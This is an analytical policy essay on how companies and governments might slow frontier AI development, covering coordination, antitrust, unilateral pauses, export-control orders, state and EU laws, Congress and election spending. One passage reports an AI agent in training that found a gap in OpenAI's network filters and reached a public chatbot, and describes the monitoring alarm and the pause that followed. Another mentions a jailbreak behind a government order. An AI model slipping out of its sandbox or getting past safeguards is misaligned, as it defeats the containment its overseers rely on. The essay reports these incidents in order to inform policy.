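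Some signatories went further in personal comments published with *Pacing the Frontier*. Leo Gao of OpenAI called the race "deadly" and wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed because the letter helps establish "common knowledge" that the companies may need to coordinate. Common knowledge means that everyone knows something and knows everyone else knows it. This is valuable in a stag hunt, where a company that wants to slow down may be racing only because it doesn't realise its rivals would prefer to slow down too.

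Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily, before the government gets involved. Pressuring companies could therefore be useful even if only a state can enforce a slowdown. Companies could agree on what to measure, how inspectors would get access and what evidence they would accept from each other. Legislators could then make these tested arrangements compulsory.

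### Obstacles to an agreement between companies

The companies have discussed agreements but have not reached one on slowing down. As of August 2026, there was no formal agreement to pause or slow down, according to *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026). The next month, Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals, but *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) warned that they might struggle to reach consensus. In the autumn, Altman presented employees with three proposals that the industry had discussed, according to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*.

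On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*. They want developers to agree on limits to how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before each increase in capability (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the post, the first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but OpenAI did not specify the threshold or how a company would pass.

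OpenAI has also decided to publish how its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text, has changed over time. It hopes this will help establish a common measure of progress, which an agreement based on capability levels would need. But *Racing to the Precipice* concludes that a race is more dangerous when competitors know how capable their rivals are, so publishing the measure before anyone has agreed to a limit carries some risk.

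#### Antitrust law

American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, because companies that agree to produce less or improve their products more slowly usually harm customers. Courts judge many such agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing their effects on competition. An agreement to share safety tests would probably be allowed under this rule, but an agreement to release models more slowly is riskier because it limits competition directly.

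Supporters of an exemption argue that agreements to slow innovation carry obvious legal risk whatever the motive, so companies will avoid even useful cooperation unless the law clearly protects them. Opponents fear that companies would use safety as an excuse to stop competing. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption "a ruse".

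In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) published anonymous answers from antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but wanted guidance from the government. One pointed to industries' long history of justifying anticompetitive standards on safety grounds. Another cited the Supreme Court's 1978 *National Society of Professional Engineers* decision, which rejected engineers' defence that competitive bidding would endanger the public. That decision may prevent courts from weighing safety against harm to competition at all. A third thought developers had already shown that their incentives were wrong, and wanted the government to regulate them in advance. The Chamber is a business lobby and did not say how many experts had answered, so its summary is a rough guide to opinion.

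Guidance seems the better first demand. The Department of Justice can tell companies whether it intends to challenge a proposed agreement by issuing a business review letter, without new legislation. Campaigners could ask developers to submit a specific agreement and ask the department to answer quickly. If developers never submit one, it becomes harder to believe that antitrust law is stopping them.

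Antitrust law is a weaker excuse for refusing to act alone, because a company can generally slow its own development without permission. A conditional pause falls somewhere in between, since a lawyer might worry that a public offer to stop if rivals stop looks like an invitation to collude. Official guidance could also settle this question.

#### Developers who refuse

A conditional pause would achieve little if one major developer is sure to refuse. As a hypothetical example, suppose six developers must all agree and each has a 90% chance of doing so. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six agree is 53%. If each has an 80% chance, it falls to 26%. Real decisions would not be independent, because companies watch each other. If the leaders agreed early, the rest might follow, as happened with cage-free eggs, but early refusals could discourage others.

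Meta and Nvidia have already rejected a slowdown. Nvidia's refusal matters less than Meta's to an agreement between developers, because Nvidia sells chips rather than competing with frontier models. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said in August it did not need to slow down when OpenAI did. Weeks later, Amodei called for everyone to slow down.

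Campaigners could ask for a condition that is easier to meet, such as agreement by the three leading developers, but other companies could then catch up while those three waited. Companies also have few lawful ways to punish an outsider. Governments have more, including trade measures like those in the ozone treaty against countries that didn't join.

OpenAI seems to accept that companies need government help. In September it said it would build voluntary standards with other developers "with or without government support". But its October paper *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes pacing as a combination of collective action by developers and government measures that "shift incentives" and help with monitoring. Those measures would provide the penalty and the verification needed for cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma.

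#### The lead over China

Even if every American developer agreed to stop, Chinese companies would still be free to continue, so countries face the same competitive pressure as companies. Amodei has argued that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead. Simple arithmetic supports this, since a longer delay would put them behind if their rivals kept the same pace.

Suppose American developers are six months ahead and Chinese developers keep advancing at the same speed. If the Americans stop, they lose their lead after six months. If they continue at half speed, they lose half a month of their lead every month, so it lasts a year. They make six months of progress in that year, so slowing down gives them six months of extra time, the same as stopping.

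Stanford's figures for March 2026 suggest a lead of months rather than years, but benchmarks may misstate the gap, especially if American companies hold back their strongest models. A lead of a few months would fall well short of the one or two extra years that Amodei thought could greatly reduce the risk.

But Chinese progress partly depends on American progress. Chinese companies that train on the output of American models would have less to copy if those models stopped improving, so the lead would shrink more slowly than in the example. Tighter controls on chip exports might also lengthen the lead. Only governments can impose such controls or negotiate a longer slowdown with China. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks that slowing the race could be harder than negotiating the nuclear arms treaties of the Cold War.

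### When a company bears the cost alone

Companies sometimes act alone despite competition. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stronger safeguards against chemical and biological weapons without waiting for its rivals, and it later described the costs as reasonable. OpenAI is a more striking example because it twice stopped some of its most important work.

In August 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI suspended reinforcement learning (which improves a model by rewarding successful behaviour) on the newest models it planned to release. This pause lasted two weeks, and OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It continued smaller training runs and still expected to release new models soon. It also introduced automatic monitoring, which added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, and said it would not pass this cost on to customers. Under the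 new procedures, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert is a false alarm. If they can't, they must pause the training run or test immediately, according to Fortune (2026).

The second pause was broader. On 20 September an AI agent in training was supposed to search a stored copy of the web, but it found a gap in OpenAI's network filters and reached a public chatbot on the internet. The monitoring system raised an alarm within 15 minutes, and human reviewers received it three minutes later, according to Beijing Business Today's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, and any use of them with tools, until it had confirmed that the gap was closed and tested the system further. IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that "our safety case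 assumed that the model could not access the live internet". The pause ended on 1 October, according to the dates in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

OpenAI said that the pause hurt it competitively, which is plausible. It was already behind Anthropic commercially. Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, reported that OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% to $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, while Anthropic's exceeded $11.5 billion. Some of OpenAI's shareholders were disappointed. OpenAI stopped twice, although the simple version of the race game implies that a company in its position would never stop.

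Pausing training may have hurt OpenAI less than it seems. ChatGPT and OpenAI's service for software developers kept running in September, so the company did not give up its current sales. OpenAI was also short of computing power earlier that month and had closed its $200 ChatGPT subscription to new customers. The pause may have freed some capacity for existing customers, although there is no evidence that this was the motive. Liu also quotes sceptics who wondered whether companies might use safety to explain away disappointing training runs, which outsiders can't easily detect.

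The pause differed from the slowdown campaigners want mainly in who faced the danger. Another escape would have hurt OpenAI directly, when fifteen states were already demanding an explanation for the attack on Hugging Face, so stopping could be the company's best choice even if every rival continued. The danger from faster AI research falls on everyone, and OpenAI would remove only part of it by stopping.

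OpenAI also knew what it had to fix and could decide for itself when to resume, whereas a pause until researchers have solved alignment has no foreseeable end. OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, was dealing with similar trouble. Beijing Business Today reported that Anthropic had moved about 150 product engineers to security and reliability work and paused non-essential training. OpenAI may therefore have expected to fall less far behind than it would have in an ordinary month.

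Campaigners can build on such cases by asking each developer to publish which kinds of incident will stop its training, who decides when it resumes and what evidence outsiders will see. A company has its own reasons to accept this and doesn't need its rivals to agree first. But the September pause lasted 11 days, and a longer slowdown needs more than repeated emergencies. After OpenAI first slowed its work on Astra, Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, said that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks*, 2026).

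## What can governments do that companies cannot, and what has lobbying them won?

A government can set rules for every developer in its territory and punish or stop any that refuses to comply. Lobbying has so far won transparency laws in a few American states and stronger requirements in the European Union, but no federal law in the United States. The most forceful American action against a developer came from the executive branch in June 2026, when officials used an existing power to force Anthropic to withdraw two models, without disclosing their reasons at the time.

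### Powers that companies lack

A law can solve a collective action problem because it applies to all competitors at once. A developer that obeys loses little ground if its rivals face the same penalty for disobeying. A law also applies to companies that would never volunteer. In July 2025 the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice on how developers could meet their duties under the EU AI Act. Meta refused to sign, but it must still meet those duties if it offers its models in the EU.

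A penalty works only if it is large enough. Let G be what a company gains by breaking a rule, F the fine, and *q* the chance that a regulator notices the breach and imposes the fine. Ignoring damage to its reputation, the company obeys when

q × F > G

The earlier example of a corporate campaign used invented costs of $3 million for publishing a safety report and $1.5 billion for a three-month delay. If a company that refuses has a 50% chance of being fined, the fine must exceed $6 million to secure the report and $3 billion to secure the delay. Few legislatures would set a fine in the billions. For an expensive demand, campaigners should therefore want a regulator that can block a release. Blocking works without anyone estimating what the delay is worth to the company.

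Governments can also compel disclosure. METR saw the examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, but only because Anthropic agreed to show them. A congressional committee, by contrast, can subpoena documents, and refusing can be a crime. This power depends on who controls the committee. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, Senator Ed Markey joked that they would need new forests for all their subpoenas, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026), which summarises a column by the technology journalist Casey Newton.

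Control over chips and exports lets a government affect developers outside its territory. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which no American developer could do by itself. But these controls work poorly on a model whose weights are already public. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) argues that a series of Supreme Court rulings has also left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating such models. A campaign for rules on open-weight models may therefore do better to press developers before they publish.

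Finally, only governments can make treaties. The first binding treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, deals with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. No treaty yet limits how capable AI systems may become. China's participation in such a treaty would matter most, and American campaigners have little influence there except through their own government.

### The export-control order of June 2026

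On 12 June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to immediately cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Export rules can treat giving a foreigner access to a controlled technology as an export, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone.

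The department and Anthropic then negotiated in private. On 26 June the department let a set of trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the controls entirely. This account comes from a letter by five Democratic senators, which Sen. Mark Warner's office published in August in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026). In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

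No corporate campaign has achieved anything close to this. Marchers had spent months asking developers for a promise about a future pause, while the department took two of the world's strongest models off the market in an afternoon. The order probably cost Anthropic a lot of money. The company's revenue that quarter was more than $11.5 billion, or about $126 million a day. If the two models brought in just a tenth of that (a guess, for illustration), losing them for 18 days would have cost about $227 million.

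But the June order covered access to finished models. A developer under such an order can keep training its next model, although the work might slow if its foreign staff lose access to current ones. Campaigners who want to slow the growth of capabilities would need a rule about training, and the June order is not a precedent for that.

#### Power without published rules

The department cited an undisclosed national security concern, which officials later described as a narrow "jailbreak", a technique that gets a model to ignore its safeguards. The order removed a danger from one model, but because researchers can find jailbreaks in most models, other developers could not tell from it which flaws they had to avoid to keep their own products.

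Executive Order 14409, which Trump had signed shortly before, set up what it called a voluntary framework for reviewing frontier models before release. On 26 June OpenAI limited access to its new model GPT-5.6 after discussions with the administration. A company may find it hard to decline a voluntary request from officials who have just shut down a rival's models. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system. By mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so outsiders didn't know which models it covered or whether it stopped developers from sharing models with other governments. Such sharing matters to safety advocates because some of the best official testers are British.

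Legal scholars and legislators had complained about this from the start. Heath (2026) argued in June that the executive order relied on broad discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability (*AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*). Gold (2026) reported that Democrats were still asking the White House for answers about the secret framework in October (*Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*).

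Officials with this much discretion can use it for purposes other than safety, and even against a developer for insisting on a safeguard. Earlier in 2026, the administration designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner (2026), the company refused to let the Pentagon use its systems without restrictions.

The five senators acknowledged that officials may have issued the June order in response to real security concerns, and there is no public evidence that it continued the same dispute. But outsiders cannot rule that out, because the department never had to show its evidence to a court or the public.

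The senators also warned that unpredictable orders would drive customers to Chinese models. They noted that one Chinese developer's share price roughly doubled after the order, and that the company OpenAI's models attacked in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because American ones refused to help. The share price may have risen for other reasons, and the senators belonged to the opposition in an election year, but their requests were sensible. They wanted the government to publish its criteria for restricting a model, notify the company, let it present technical evidence, and give it a way to appeal. Advocates who want the government to be able to block dangerous models have good reason to make the same requests, since a future administration could use unlimited power against the most careful developer.

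### What have legislatures passed?

California's first attempt, SB 1047, would have been the strongest American AI safety law. The bill, by state senator Scott Wiener, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down completely, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or $500 million of damage. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, objecting that a law based on a model's size could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller models caused the harm.

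Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, and in September 2025 he signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but applies its main duties only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and send California summaries of the risks from models they use internally. They must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers and prohibits false statements about catastrophic risk. It drops the earlier bill's audits and its ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models.

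New York's RAISE Act became weaker in a similar way. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it only after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law and cut the fines by 90 percent. New York kept a shorter deadline than California's for reporting incidents and created an office to oversee developers.

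The EU AI Act goes further than either. Every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of these models must also test them, assess and reduce the risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to withdraw it from the market.

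| Measure | Main safety duties | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Safety plan, shutdown, yearly audit, no release at unreasonable risk | 10% of the cost of training computation, then 30% | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 (California) | Published framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
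| RAISE Act (New York) | Published framework, incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act (models with systemic risk) | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines possible since August 2026 |

The American fines are tiny for a frontier developer. OpenAI's revenue of $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 comes to about $1 million every 20 minutes. At that rate of revenue, the largest European fine would be about $800 million. By the inequality above, a 50% chance of the European fine would easily deter a company from skipping a $3 million report, while the same chance of California's fine would not. Neither fine would be enough to make a company accept the $1.5 billion delay, but the Commission's power to order a model's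 withdrawal might be.

A small fine may still have some effect, because a company that sells to banks and governments does not want a court to find that it lied about safety. But this depends on enforcement, and there has been very little of it. Only California's attorney general can sue under SB 53, so The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex but could not take it to court. That accusation is still the best-known test of the law. New York's law isn't in force yet, and Europe's regulators gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models only four months ago. Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the European market before August 2025 into compliance.

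These laws also took a long time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, more than five years before it could fine a developer of a general-purpose model. Late in the negotiations, France, Germany and Italy tried to replace the binding duties for such models with self-regulation. In California, almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the day SB 53 took effect. Lobbying a legislature is therefore a poor way to respond to a model that will be on sale next month. In that case the company is the better target, even though its promise is weaker than a law.

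It is hard to say how much of this the advocates won. They helped to write and pass the state bills, and SB 1047 probably made SB 53 look moderate. But the requirements that two governors accepted were mostly for disclosure, which the leading developers already practised in some form. The laws should have the most effect on companies that disclosed little, and they make it harder for the others to go back on what they publish.

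### One senator's objection

A veto point is a stage in lawmaking at which one person or body can stop a measure. An American federal bill usually faces at least five: a committee, the leaders who decide what comes to a vote, the Senate's requirement of 60 votes out of 100 to end debate on most bills, the other house, and the president. If a hypothetical bill has an independent 70% chance of passing each one, it has a 17% chance of becoming law. Supporters who raise the chance at one stage to 90% increase the overall chance only to 22%, while opponents who cut it to 10% at one stage reduce the overall chance to about 2%. The same amount of lobbying therefore achieves much more for a bill's opponents than for its supporters.

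On 29 September 2026, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia tried to skip several of these stages by asking the Senate to pass a bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that fails if any senator objects (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the committee responsible for AI, objected, so the request failed.

Under the bill, an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department would have set enforceable technical standards and security controls, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Developers would have had to give the board access to new frontier models at least 45 days before release, put safety plans in place and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Warner called the bill "as pared down as possible".

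Warner's earlier bill, from July, would instead have required developers to give their model weights to the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, at least 21 days before release, with fines of at least $100,000 for each day of violation (PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026)). OpenAI takes in about that much revenue every two minutes. Curi (2026), in *Inside Sen. Mark Warner's AI plan*, reported that Warner had made AI a defining issue of his re-election campaign, which may help explain both bills.

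Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he preferred a role for "independent judges". He also objected that the bill did not deal with the "patchwork" of state laws and that the United States was in a race with China. Congress, he said, must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner".

The first of these objections deserves an answer after what the Commerce Department did in June, although a board with published standards would be easier to challenge than the secret process it would replace. The complaint about haste is also fair, because the bill did not yet have a number and no committee had examined it. But Cruz ran the committee that could have examined it. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that same morning that his negotiations with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar had stalled and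 that the committee would not act before the election.

Those negotiations had looked more promising two weeks earlier. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that imposed a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, in exchange for overriding state AI laws. There were many other proposals. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wanted the Energy Department to test advanced models for dangers including loss of control. In the House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran wanted to require a "kill switch" in every powerful model and let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down. Senator John Kennedy, a Republican, wanted a kill switch that companies would control, and planned to seek unanimous consent for it on 16 September. Kennedy told Everett and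 Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that anything broader "would be impossible" before the elections.

There was therefore no shortage of ideas, but Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found in mid-September that no bill had a critical mass of support. Trump called the fears a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. House Speaker Mike Johnson said that companies could police themselves. On the day Cruz objected, Trump and Johnson were at the White House with the executives who signed the voluntary accord.

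Warner had friendly colleagues in both parties, but a bill needs the support of the people who control each stage. ControlAI has given more than 100 briefings to members of Congress and their staff, but such briefings achieve little if the committee chair, the Speaker or the president is still opposed. Pressure on the federal government makes most sense when those few people can be persuaded or are about to be replaced.

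### Ways around the legislature

#### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can act against a developer without waiting for a new law. The 20 concessions over OpenAI's restructuring are still the best example, because OpenAI needed the consent of two attorneys general and campaigners had to persuade only them.

After the attack on Hugging Face, fifteen states could only demand an explanation, because OpenAI was not asking them for anything. An attorney general can do more only if the company has broken a law. Consumer protection laws, for instance, forbid misleading customers, so they might cover a developer that falsely claimed to have tested a model, but they are of little use against one that admits it did no tests.

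Attorneys general have also defended the states' power to write stronger laws. In May 2025, forty of them, from both parties, urged Congress to reject a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Most states elect their attorney general, and a Republican in the office can investigate a technology company without waiting for the party's leaders in Washington. This independence makes attorneys general promising targets for advocates when a developer needs official permission or appears to have deceived people.

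#### Data centre ballots

Voters can sometimes make law themselves. On 3 November 2026 they rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Newsroom America counts bans or restrictions in at least 38 jurisdictions. By either count, these measures succeeded far more often than AI bills do in Congress. No committee chair or governor can block a ballot measure, so the difference suggests that veto points hold back AI legislation more than public opinion does.

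Goldman Sachs warned investors that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data centre capacity, according to *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026). Frontier developers need that capacity for training, so opponents of data centres may slow frontier AI development more than the protesters who marched for that purpose.

It would be a clumsy kind of pacing, though. A developer short of computing power could serve fewer customers and keep training at full speed. Newton points out that companies can also move data centres to other states, other countries or "even into space". A shortage only in America would shrink its lead over China, and a construction ban wouldn't require anyone to test a model. Many supporters of these measures worry about electricity bills and water, so a company that paid for its own power plant might satisfy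 them without becoming safer. For safety advocates, the ballots are more useful as evidence to show legislators than as a policy.

### Money in the midterms

The AI industry spends money on both lobbying and elections. OpenAI disclosed spending $260,000 on federal lobbying in 2023 and $1.76 million in 2024. Meta spent about $24 million on lobbying in 2024, though that covers all subjects, not just AI. The industry's election spending has since grown much larger than AI developers' lobbying spending. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) found that AI companies, executives and investors had given over $180 million to political groups before the 2026 midterms.

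Most of this went to two networks of super PACs, committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which launched in August 2025 with about $100 million, wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are among the largest donors. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave it $1 million. Anthropic also gave millions to an associated non-profit, on condition that the money not go to elections.

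The second network shows that the dispute is not simply between campaigners and industry, because the best-funded group in favor of regulation depends on money from a frontier developer that would have to obey the rules. Safety groups that work alongside Public First can expect opponents to repeat the charge of regulatory capture.

According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), the two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, in which parties choose their candidates. Of this, $21.3 million, or 42%, was spent for or against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act who ran for Congress in New York City and finished second. Stan gives slightly higher figures, with Leading the Future spending more than $8.1 million against Bores and Public First about $15 million supporting him.

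That result could frighten other legislators, because Bores wrote an AI safety law and then lost a primary in which millions of dollars were spent against him. But the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and Bores's supporters spent nearly twice as much as those attacking him. The race shows that the industry will spend heavily to punish a legislator, but not that voters object to his law or that money decided the outcome.

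In the general election, the industry spent little on close races. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. The most it spent on a close race was $4.8 million, in support of the Republican Darline Graham in South Carolina. She lost the Senate seat to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". The tracker Tech Influence Watch put total AI super PAC spending for the cycle at $79 million across 68 seats.

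The advertisements often had little to do with AI. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns. One praised a Democrat in Utah for fighting "against MAGA", Trump's movement, while another called a Republican in Texas a "MAGA warrior". Both networks have an arm for each party. The industry would presumably have advertised light regulation of AI if it thought voters wanted it.

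Even the donors seem to have been disappointed. In October Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. But Leading the Future still had just over $20 million after the election, and a super PAC can influence a legislator who only expects it to spend. Safety groups should also be careful about claiming credit for the results. Hashim writes that safety PACs "won big", but most of the Republicans backed by either network lost, in a year when voters were turning against Republicans anyway.

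#### What do voters want?

Polls show broad support for regulation. Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly. Only 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. A more recent poll by *Transformer* found that voters want the next president to back an AI slowdown.

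Polls that ask whether people support safety rules don't measure whether they will change their vote over them. Hashim, a supporter of regulation, concluded that AI had not decided people's votes in November except in certain local races and ballot measures. Smith (2026) similarly writes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that AI was rarely the campaign's headline issue. The Democrats' victory had more to do with high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, so campaigners gained a friendlier Congress mostly by luck.

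### The next Congress

The elections removed some of the people who had blocked federal legislation. *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) reported that Democrats had taken at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. From January 2027 Johnson will no longer decide what the House votes on, and Cruz will no longer chair the Senate's commerce committee. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, is in line to replace him. Cantwell has called for strong federal standards and independent testing, and released a plan in the autumn for dealing with catastrophic risks from AI, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

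Bills can still be blocked in other ways. Any senator can object to unanimous consent, so most bills will need 60 votes. Hashim, writing the morning after the election, thought Democrats might end up with 56 Senate seats and as many as 261 in the House. They would then need four Republican senators to end debate. Trump can also veto any bill that passes, as Revell (2026) notes in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI*. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so on Hashim's numbers Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives.

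Hashim predicted that in early 2027 Congress would pass a bill setting tough safety standards and requiring the most powerful models to be tested and approved. He thought Trump might even sign it, because the companies were softening their opposition and Trump hates losing. That is a guess, since Trump is unpredictable. Newton was more cautious, recalling that Congress argued about social media for years after 2016 without passing meaningful regulation.

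Democrats do not yet agree on a plan. The most developed one is a 269-page draft of a Great American AI Act, which Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published in June. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), its binding duties fall on large frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They would have to publish frontier safety frameworks that address whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

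The draft's wording gives some support to that complaint. *The Great American AI Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) defines acceptable mitigation of catastrophic risk with reference to a model's "anticipated benefits". A developer that expects its next model to cure diseases could argue that those benefits justify a good deal of danger.

Trahan has said the bill should "just be the start". She wants the Commerce Department to be responsible for AI safety "out in the open where the public can see it", which would improve on the secret framework. After the election, she argued in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* that Democrats could not wait until the 2028 presidential election to act (Trahan, 2026). Other House Democrats prefer different tools. One proposed in the autumn to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, which would penalize developers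 in proportion to the damage. But lawsuits come after the harm, and no developer could pay for a catastrophe.

#### The price of a federal law

The hardest question for safety advocates is federal pre-emption of state AI laws, which the industry and its allies have sought without offering much in return. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, and a second attempt failed later that year. In December Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funds from states that had them. An executive order can't repeal a state law, and six senators led by Brian Schatz have introduced a bill to cancel the order (Office of Sen. Brian Schatz).

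The newer proposals would limit state laws but give something in return. Obernolte and Trahan's plan would stop states from regulating how companies build AI for three years, while leaving them free to regulate its use. Critics point out that how AI is built matters most for safety. The Senate negotiators' draft would also have overridden state laws, but it included a power to block unsafe models, which no state has.

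Whether such a trade reduces risk depends on what advocates would give up. SB 53 and the RAISE Act mainly require published frameworks, so replacing them with a federal law that requires the same would lose little and would cover developers nationwide. Illinois also requires outside audits, and replacing those with another published document would weaken oversight. A freeze also stops states from responding to new dangers, and three years is a long time when the leading developers replace their best models every few months. A federal power to block releases could be worth the freeze if officials will use it, but if they chose not to, the states could not step in.

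Advocates could ask for a federal minimum that states may exceed, as Cantwell's objection to weak pre-emption implies. Congress has written other laws this way. But the main thing the industry wants from a federal law is to escape state regulation, and a bill that didn't offer this would probably face opposition from Leading the Future, which has $20 million left, and from a president who has already tried to override the states.

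## What happened when other industries policed themselves?

Chemical, nuclear and clothing companies tried policing themselves, usually after a disaster, long before House Speaker Mike Johnson suggested that AI companies could do so. It worked when companies had a lot to lose by ignoring the rules or something to gain by following them. Otherwise, companies tended to join these programs to improve their reputations and change little.

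### Chemicals: a scheme without penalties

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Americans were already losing confidence in the chemical industry. The share with a favourable opinion of it fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Polls found that most people didn't distinguish one company from another, so one company's carelessness hurt the rest. In 1989 the industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which all its members had to adopt.

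As King and Lenox explain in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the programme listed more than 100 management practices but let each company set its own targets. Its pollution code required "ongoing reduction" of waste without saying how much, so a company could in principle comply by using less paper in its offices. Chief executives signed an annual assessment of their own company's progress, which no outsider had to check. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the rules, but it had never done so.

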